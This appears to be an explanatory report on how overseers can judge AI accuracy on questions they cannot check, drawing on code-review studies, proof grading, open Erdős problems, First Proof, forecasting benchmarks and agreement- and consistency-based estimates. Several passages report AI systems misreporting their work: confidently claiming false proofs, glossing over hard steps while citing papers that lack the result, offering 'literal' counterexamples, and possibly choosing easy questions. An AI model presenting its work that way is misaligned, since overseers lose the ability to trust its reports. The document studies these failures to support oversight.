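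Another objection is that chat is a poor stand-in for uncheckable questions, because people judge it fairly well. Most people can tell whether a travel plan answers their request or an email sounds polite, so such requests are fuzzy but still checkable. Even if mathematics training had raised the win rate all the way to 61.2%, that would have shown only that skill on questions with answer keys carries over to questions people judge well. An overseer would still have little evidence about the AI's accuracy on a safety argument or legal memo that she judges badly.

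*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) proposes having specialists spend a small amount of time writing criteria for automatic scoring in financial services, where only they can judge some results. This could make training cheaper, but specialists would still have to grade some of the finished work to find out whether a model had met the criteria but got the substance wrong.

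## Studies that grade the same work twice

Most experiments so far compare scores on different questions, so a drop in accuracy may come from the change of questions. Some researchers avoid this by grading the same work twice. They run an automatic check on AI outputs, then have experts carefully review the same outputs. The check covers only part of what matters, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a solution ends in the right number. Comparing the two sets of grades shows how often work that passes the check is also sound in other ways.

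### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs and 60 of them pass the check. Experts then find that 30 of those 60 are sound, along with 2 of the 40 that failed.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fails the check | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Of the 100 outputs, 60 pass, but only 30 of those are sound. In total, 32 outputs are sound, so an overseer who took the 60% pass rate as the share of sound work would overestimate that share by 28 percentage points.

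The check is still useful. A pass raises the chance that an output is sound from 32% to 50%, and a failure lowers it to 5%. A failure is more reliable evidence of bad work than a pass is of good work, because nearly half of the unsound outputs also pass.

The pass rate can also rise while passing outputs become less likely to be sound. Suppose 80 of a newer model's 100 outputs pass and 32 of those are sound. The pass rate has risen by 20 points, but the chance that a passing output is sound has dropped from 50% to 40%. The overseer would miss this drop if she kept using the old figure. She would need experts to review some of the new model's passing work.

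### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) is an early comparison for software. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human developers had already done the tasks, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for them that the model couldn't see. The model's code passed all of these tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points.

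METR staff then read 15 of the model's solutions, leaving out runs in which it had found the human solution online. They judged whether each project could add the code without substantial extra work. All 15 fell short of that standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Solutions that passed (4) | Solutions that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
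| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the core of the code worked, but the other faults were about as common in the solutions that passed as in those that failed. However, only four solutions passed. Even if 60% of passing solutions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 2.5% of the time. The staff also weren't maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They guessed that the four passing solutions needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

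For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions to 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The solutions came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models made 475 attempts, and 265 (56%) passed the tests. On average, the share that maintainers would merge was 35 points lower, or about 21%. A passing solution therefore had roughly a 37% chance of acceptance.

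But the maintainers were strict with human work too, accepting only 68% of 47 solutions that the projects had merged. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which raises the 37% to about 55%. By this measure, roughly half of the passing solutions were still not good enough.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI code as often as good human code. It also relies on only 47 human solutions, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 53% to 81%. The adjusted figure for passing AI solutions could then be from 46% to 71%, even if the 37% were exact. The size of the gap is uncertain, but strict reviewers probably don't explain all of it.

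Failing the tests was much more conclusive than passing them. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution for only one of the problems.

Some of the maintainers' objections were that the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, while others were about style or the project's standards. Badly formatted code may still work, so the rejection rate overstates how often passing code was wrong.

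A higher pass rate didn't always mean more acceptable code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share of solutions that maintainers accepted barely rose. Most of the change was from solutions that failed the tests to solutions that passed but had poor code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. METR estimated that the gap between passing and acceptance was widening by almost 10 points a year, but treated this as weak evidence because the result depended on which models it included.

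The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and stronger models have since come out. The results are therefore better evidence about how well passing tests indicates code quality than about what AI systems can learn to do.

### Right answers and valid proofs

In mathematics, judging the proof behind a final answer usually takes an expert. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges grade more than 5,000 proofs by AI models. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying. Most of the problems came from school and university competitions.

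In one part of the study, the researchers took solutions that reached the known final answer and had judges check the proofs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores for final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by only 8% but lowered o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. About nine in ten of Gemini's right answers therefore came with a valid proof, compared with about two in three of o3's.

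The judges made mistakes too. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p of about 5%. If judges wrongly reject 5% of valid proofs, even a model that always proves its answers will appear to lose 5%. Grading errors could therefore explain much of Gemini's loss but only a small part of o3's.

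Dekoninck and colleagues also found that right answers had invalid proofs more often on harder problems. An overseer who used easy problems to estimate how often a right answer comes with a valid proof would overestimate the rate on hard ones.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, compared models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and 60 that required proofs. Human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7.

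| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (olympiad version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The short-answer problems and the proof problems are different, so this isn't strictly double grading, and the drop from one column to the next may partly reflect harder problems. But the models can still be compared within each column, because they all got the same problems. DeepSeek R1 and o3 were almost equal on short answers but 26 points apart on basic proofs. Gemini Deep Think's large lead calls for some caution, since its developers created these tests and used them while building it.

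The two studies also differ in their results for OpenAI's models. In the first, o3 was much worse than o4-mini at backing up right answers with proofs. In the second, o3 wrote better proofs than o4-mini despite scoring lower on short answers. The studies used different problems, instructions and graders. An overseer therefore can't assume that a right answer is equally good evidence of a sound proof on different sets of problems.

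The gap has since narrowed sharply for the best models, at least on competition problems. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem proof contest. The best model released before the contest scored just below 5%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena testing platform. On the 2026 contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98%, about the same as the 97% it scored on each of two recent short-answer contests.

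GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82% and 78% on short-answer problems, but 95% and 47% on the 2026 proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that such small proof contests can't rank models reliably, though a 48-point difference is large.

The gap may have narrowed because proofs have become easier to check, rather than because a right answer has become better evidence of a valid proof. In the 2026 contest, a panel of AI graders gave almost every solution the same score as the human reviewers did. Developers could use graders like these to train models on proofs directly, so skill at proofs would no longer have to carry over from skill at short answers. Proofs may therefore no longer count as uncheckable work.

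Models also earned their strong proof scores in contests where the statements to prove were true. When researchers changed statements from recent papers to make them false, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 38% of the time, though GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the olympiad.

### Research that ran smoothly and failed review

Some parts of a research project are fairly easy to check, such as whether the experiments run, and others need expert judgement, such as whether the experiments answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on both. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting distribution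 shift in models that work with tables of data.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits. They completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

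The researchers who wrote the human papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other scored 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". Both reviewers said the data and experiments were poorly justified. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

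Two rejections are too few to show how often such research fails. If agents' papers deserved acceptance half the time, two in a row would be rejected one time in four. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same failures, so the cause is less likely to be a quirk of one model or its software.

Conference reviewers often disagree too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two reviewers in this study also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, the AI papers were not borderline, and both reviewers were confident in their scores. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge them. They also disclosed that some of the core team were already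 known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly without human help.

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The engineering went much better than that. Someone who had seen only the engineering might reasonably have raised the 30% estimate, but both papers failed.

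An AI reviewer also read the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but usually gave a "weak reject" to work they rejected outright. A reviewer like this could become an inexpensive check on research if it accepts sound work as well as rejecting bad work, but neither paper was good enough to test that.

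## Open problems and forecasts whose answers came later

In most of the studies so far, someone had an answer key, or could have written one, before the AI began. A few groups have instead given AI systems questions that nobody had answered and graded the responses later. These tests come closest to the overseer's 200 ungraded questions, because a system can't copy an answer that no one has written down. Most of the questions come from mathematics, where a proof can take decades to find but only weeks to check, and from forecasting, where the outcome later becomes known.

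### Seven hundred open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unproved conjectures, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects in an online database. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran an AI system called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database then listed as open. Aletheia uses Google's Gemini model in three separate roles, to write a solution, check it for mistakes, and revise it. The cycle repeats until the checker approves a solution or the system gives up.

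*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of them, and the other 12 were too ambiguous to grade.

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't mean | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the question he meant | 13 | 6.5% |

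Of the 200 solutions, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, including 50 that missed the point of the problem. In most of those 50, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one. Others relied on an omission or copying error that made the problem too easy. In one case, the flaw was in Erdős's own paper.

Eight of the 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia had found five of those solutions in the literature and apparently worked out the other three itself. The remaining five results seemed new, down from nine before the researchers searched the literature more thoroughly. Their experts thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

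Aletheia did much better on competition problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 93% on the 30 advanced proof problems from Luong and colleagues' olympiad-style test. It answered 29 of them and scored 96% on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% but got more than 82% of its answers right.

Those scores came from a January 2026 version of the underlying model, while the Erdős run used a substantially weaker version from November. But the November version was newer than the one that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the change of model probably explains only part of the fall from 96% to 31.5%, or to 6.5% on the stricter count.

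### Problems solved and claims that are right

A system's record on open problems can be measured by the share of problems it solves or by the share of its claimed solutions that are right. Aletheia correctly answered 13 of 700 problems as Erdős meant them, or about 2%. It made 200 claims that mathematicians could grade, so 6.5% of those claims were right. The first rate matters to someone deciding whether the system is worth running, and the second to an overseer deciding whether to trust an answer it has given. If a system solves two problems in 100 and reports that it could not solve the other 98, its solve rate is only 2%, but the overseer can rely on both of its answers.

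The share of a system's claimed solutions that are correct depends on how many of the problems it can solve. Suppose it falsely claims to have solved one in five of the problems it can't solve. Out of 1,000 competition problems, it solves 900 and falsely claims to have solved 20 of the other 100, so 98% of its claims are correct. Out of 1,000 open problems, it solves 20 and falsely claims to have solved 196 of the other 980. Only 9% of its claims are then correct, even though it makes false claims at the same rate on problems it can't solve.

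Something similar may have happened to Aletheia. If it answered just under 60% of the PhD-level exercises and got 82% of those right, it solved about half of the exercises and gave wrong answers to roughly a fifth of the ones it didn't solve. In the Erdős run, it had no technically correct solution to about 625 problems, excluding the ambiguous ones, and it offered flawed solutions to 137 (22%) of them. The exercise figures are rough and the underlying models were different, so the match could be a coincidence.

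If this false-claim rate carried over to uncheckable questions, an overseer could use it to estimate how many of a system's claimed answers are right. Suppose a system claims to answer 60 of 200 questions and reports that it can't answer the other 140. With a false-claim rate of 20%, and assuming the system always reports the answers it gets right, it would be expected to have solved 25 questions and made false claims about 35 of the other 175, so about 42% of its claims would be right. But this estimate is very sensitive to the rate. At 10%, about 44 of the 60 claims would be right, and at 30%, none would be.

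Announcements also tend to feature striking successes, which makes it hard to learn either rate from them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. OpenAI's models produced purported solutions to 125 of them, 70 by counterexample and 55 by proof. An AI reviewer approved 84% of these solutions, but the researchers didn't ask experts to grade them. The approval rate is a poor substitute for accuracy, since Aletheia's checker had approved its solutions too. Some of the counterexamples also seem to refute a conjecture only as worded, not as intended. One was a graph with a single point, labelled a "literal counterexample" in the model's answer.

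### Problems with unpublished solutions

An open problem may be impossibly hard or badly worded, and no one can be sure in advance. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids some of this uncertainty by using problems that mathematicians have recently solved but not published. These problems stand in for open ones, and the AI has had little chance to read the solutions. The project tests only the ability to prove a statement that someone else has already formulated, which *First Proof* (2026) describes as the final and most well-specified stage of research.

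The first ten problems came out in February 2026. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, leading models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia twice, with different underlying models, and both times it offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged four of the six solutions correct in one run and five in the other.

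Feng and colleagues also give a best-of-two result, in which Aletheia solved all six problems. This is a fair measure of what the system can produce, but someone has to grade both attempts to know which to keep. An overseer who couldn't grade them would do better to expect the combined result of the two runs, which was nine correct solutions out of 12. OpenAI's entry had the same limitation, since for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment", according to its *First Proof submissions*.

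For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees, who didn't know which system had written which solution. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one of the four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this isn't a 70% score for any one system. An overseer who used this result to estimate a single system's accuracy would be assuming that she could always pick a system that had got the problem right.

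Judging by the referees' comments, such work is also hard to check quickly. The solutions tended to go through routine steps meticulously and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who could follow only the easy parts would have found the argument careful.

The third batch, in October 2026, penalized wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem blank. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven of the ten right, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, which uses Astra and several other models together, got nine. Every submission from a system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, contained major errors.

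First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, submitted no solution to some of the problems. A blank counts against the share of problems a system solves but not against the share of its claims that are right. For example, a system that answered five of the ten problems and got three right would have solved 30% of the problems, compared with Astra's 70%, but 60% of its claims would be right.

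### Near-perfect scores and unsolved problems

Astra did much better on problems that people had already solved than on open ones. It scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, but when Epoch AI tested it on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget, it solved two.

| Problems | Who had a solution beforehand | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The problem's author | 97.6% |
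| First Proof, third batch | The mathematician who contributed it | 70% |
| Epoch AI's open Erdős problems | Nobody, as far as is known | 3% |

The three tests differ in other ways too. FrontierMath mostly requires a final answer, while First Proof requires a full proof. The Erdős problems were ones left unsolved after earlier AI systems had gone through the same database and solved some of the easier ones. An overseer should therefore not attribute the drop from 97.6% to 3% to the lack of an answer key.

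These figures are also shares of problems solved, which don't measure how often a system's claimed solutions are correct. Astra would have solved 2 of the 68 Erdős problems whether it reported failure on the other 66 or claimed to have solved them all. But all of its claimed solutions would have been correct in the first case and only 3% in the second, which is a big difference for an overseer.

A near-perfect score also can't distinguish between the models that reach it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on a 2026 competition with short numerical answers. On research-level problems in theoretical computer science, *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports proof coverage over five runs of 18.1% for GPT-5.5 and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The two tests use different measures, so the size of the drop from 100% means little, but GPT-5.5's proof coverage was about four times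 that of Claude Opus 4.8.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

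The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

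About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean catches mistakes such as a sign error that breaks a proof. For the rest, readers have to trust the model or check the reasoning themselves. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean check, Infobae reports.

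Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the problem people wanted solved. A mathematician still has to confirm that, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten earlier Astra results that had passed a Lean check. In the Erdős run, 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions answered the wrong question, and all 50 could have passed a Lean check. Mismatches are probably rarer for famous conjectures, because many mathematicians agree on what those conjectures mean.

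So far, there is good reason to trust the reasoning in the Lean-checked results more, but the corrections don't provide an error rate for either group. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, which would be an excellent record if experts had read all 722 carefully. Some may be very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. An error in a paper like that could go unnoticed for a long time.

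A random sample would be more informative than waiting for complaints. If experts graded 60 manuscripts chosen at random from those without a Lean check and found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the rate of serious errors in that group below about 5%. This estimate would cover only work that OpenAI had chosen to publish, so it wouldn't show how often the model had claimed false solutions to the other problems. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too.

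### Hard problems and neglected ones

Some of the questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. If so, part of its success may come from choosing questions it could answer. An overseer asks the questions she needs answered, so she can't count on the model doing as well on them.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved, though people also tend to assume that an open problem has defeated many experts. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that other people had published. Bloom explained that "open" in his database meant that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

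Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of them, though the paper's authors seemed unaware that they had settled an Erdős problem. Another was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

Whether this matters to an overseer depends on why she can't check the answers to her questions. If experts could answer them but nobody has had the time, neglected problems are a reasonable comparison, so Aletheia's successes are relevant. If experts have tried and failed, those successes are barely relevant, and the 66 problems that Astra didn't solve are a better guide to what she can expect.

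Neither open problems nor forecasts are much like questions whose answers nobody could recognise. Mathematicians could reject 137 of Aletheia's solutions because a flawed proof contains a mistake that a trained reader can point to. A bad plan for keeping a powerful AI system safe may contain no such mistake, only a false assumption about how the system will behave.

### Forecasts that events have settled

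Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known, without anyone having to follow the reasoning behind them. The usual measure is the Brier score. For an event given probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is an ongoing test that asks AI models and people about events that haven't happened yet, so neither can look up the answers. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an average score of 0.101 after adjusting for question difficulty, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, averaged 0.081. The institute projected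 that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with more than a year's uncertainty. These scores are now a year old, and newer models may well have closed some of the gap.

An overseer can check whether events to which a model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the result is strong evidence about similar forecasts. But many questions in ForecastBench concern things like prices and economic statistics a few weeks or months ahead, for which there is plenty of past data. There is much less relevant data for a forecast about the effects of a new technology in 2080.

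The institute has some evidence on whether human forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions carries over to distant ones. In 2022, it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters answered questions about the next few years and estimated the risk of catastrophes by 2100. The two groups disagreed widely about the distant risks. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster.

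By 2025, events had settled some of the near-term questions, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Participants' accuracy on the near-term questions did not correlate with their views of the long-run risks. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, experts gave an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters a 2.3% chance, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

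Near-term skill may still help with long-run questions. The results covered only a few dozen questions, and several of them depended on the same trends, so luck may have hidden a real difference in skill. Or good forecasters may judge distant risks better on average but still disagree with one another. Either way, the near-term scores would not have helped anyone decide between 1% and 6%.

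## Correlations across models and estimates made without answers

Models that do well on one set of questions usually do well on others. If this also held for uncheckable questions, an overseer could use scores on checkable ones to choose between models, and perhaps to estimate how accurate each would be on the uncheckable ones. Researchers have also looked for signs of accuracy that need no answer key, such as whether models agree, whether a model contradicts itself, and how confident it is.

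### Accuracy on the line

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many designs. They scored each model on pictures like those it was trained on and on pictures from a different source, then plotted one score against the other.

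The researchers used a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many pairs of test sets, the points then fell almost exactly on a straight line. In one comparison of 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the transformed scores. For satellite photographs from later years, it accounted for 98.4% across 162 models. Training a model for longer or on more pictures moved it along the same line.

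Accuracy usually fell on the new pictures, even when the line fitted almost perfectly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line to one such pair of test sets. By that line, a model that gets 95% of the original pictures right would get about 84% of the new ones, and a model that gets 80% would get about 64%.

The drop can be much larger without weakening the correlation. Suppose three models have these scores:

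| Model | Questions the overseer can grade | Questions she can't grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
| B | 90% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 35% |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, because each model loses 60 points. An overseer who picked model C for its 95% would get the best of the three, but C would be wrong about 65% of the questions she can't grade. The correlation would also be 1 if the last column were 78%, 88% and 93%.

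She could predict C's 35% if she knew A's and B's scores on the second set, since two points are enough to draw a line. But someone would have to grade answers to the second set to get those scores.

Sometimes accuracy on familiar data barely predicts accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers that look for tumours in images of tissue. Among models that were right 95% of the time on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently. An overseer with only the familiar images would have had no reason to prefer one of these models to another.

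The correlation can even be negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers trained models on coloured digits whose colour was a weak clue to the right answer, and made some of the training labels wrong. They then tested the models on correctly labelled digits for which colour was a less reliable clue. When few training labels were wrong, models that did better on the original kind of data also did better on the new kind, but when many were wrong, models that did better on the original kind did worse on the new kind. In a similar experiment with satellite photographs, the correlation stayed positive when the researchers stopped training before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

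### One factor behind many benchmarks

Language models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models tested on both benchmarks in a pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

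Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If a single sum accounts for most of that variation, one number describes a model's scores fairly well, and researchers call what it measures a general factor.

Several studies have found a large general factor, though its size depends on the choice of models, benchmarks and method. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The share was 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 79% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation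 of 0.04 between a programming benchmark and MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU.

After removing the general factor, Epoch AI also found a second component, which was small and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their general ability would suggest. The top five were all Claude models from Anthropic, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

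Including models from many years also makes correlations look stronger. As Epoch AI points out, almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. But an overseer usually chooses among recent models of similar ability. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, and scores on the first are spread only a third as widely among the models she is considering. By a standard formula, the correlation among those models would be about 0.57.

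A general factor could arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

If one ability lies behind everything, it probably helps on uncheckable questions too. If developers have to improve each ability separately, the ones they can't measure will be the hardest to improve and may lag behind. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for this second, contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The experiment in which two models had almost equal mathematics scores but very different win rates in chat is also evidence for it.

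Even a deep general factor would not give the overseer an accuracy figure for uncheckable questions. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. To convert a model's index into an expected score on a particular benchmark, it uses a curve fitted to the scores that models have already earned on that benchmark. Nobody can fit such a curve for questions without graded answers.

### Agreement between models

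An overseer can measure how often two models agree without knowing the right answers. Baek and colleagues found that for neural networks, the type of model behind modern AI, this agreement closely follows accuracy. When the accuracy of many image classifiers on new pictures, plotted against their accuracy on old ones, fell on a line, the agreement between pairs of classifiers also fell on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept.

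The overseer can use this to estimate accuracy on the new pictures without having answers for them. She measures how often each pair of models agrees on the old pictures and on the new ones, then fits a line through the results, with each pair as a point. She grades each model on the old pictures only and uses the agreement line to convert that score into an estimate for the new ones. Baek and colleagues got somewhat better estimates from a version that also used each model's agreement with the others.

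In eight comparisons where the linear relationship held, the better version's estimates had average errors of between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. The largest was for the pair of test sets in the earlier example. For a model with 95% accuracy on one set, the accuracy line gave about 84% on the other, while the agreement line would have predicted about 88%.

Users can also tell when the method is likely to fail, because agreement between models doesn't fall on a clear line. This happened with the tumour images and a set of wildlife photographs, where accuracy didn't fall on a clear line either. The estimates for these images were off by about 5 points on average, which was still better than most of the alternatives.

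Baek and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the two lines match, and the match didn't hold for older kinds of machine learning model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems.

Agreement between models can overstate their accuracy when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, but each is still only 80% accurate.

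*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports this effect in image classifiers that had learned to use a misleading clue. For example, if most training pictures of cows show grass, several models may learn to use grass to recognise cows. They will then give the same wrong answer for a cow on a beach. In the tests with such clues, the models agreed more often than the pattern for accuracy would suggest, so an overseer who relied on agreement would have overestimated their accuracy.

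### Consistency checks

An overseer can detect some errors by comparing a model's answers with one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, because a team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament. If it gives a lower figure, at least one forecast is wrong, though the overseer can't tell which.

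In general, a consistency check needs a relation between questions that guarantees a relation between their right answers. The overseer must be able to verify both relations, but she doesn't need to know any of the answers.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. The program rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change the rating. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then lowered this to zero after Black played the move the program had recommended.

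Random sampling also missed many failures, since a search designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many. Strengthening the program by having it examine eight times as many possibilities before rating a position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

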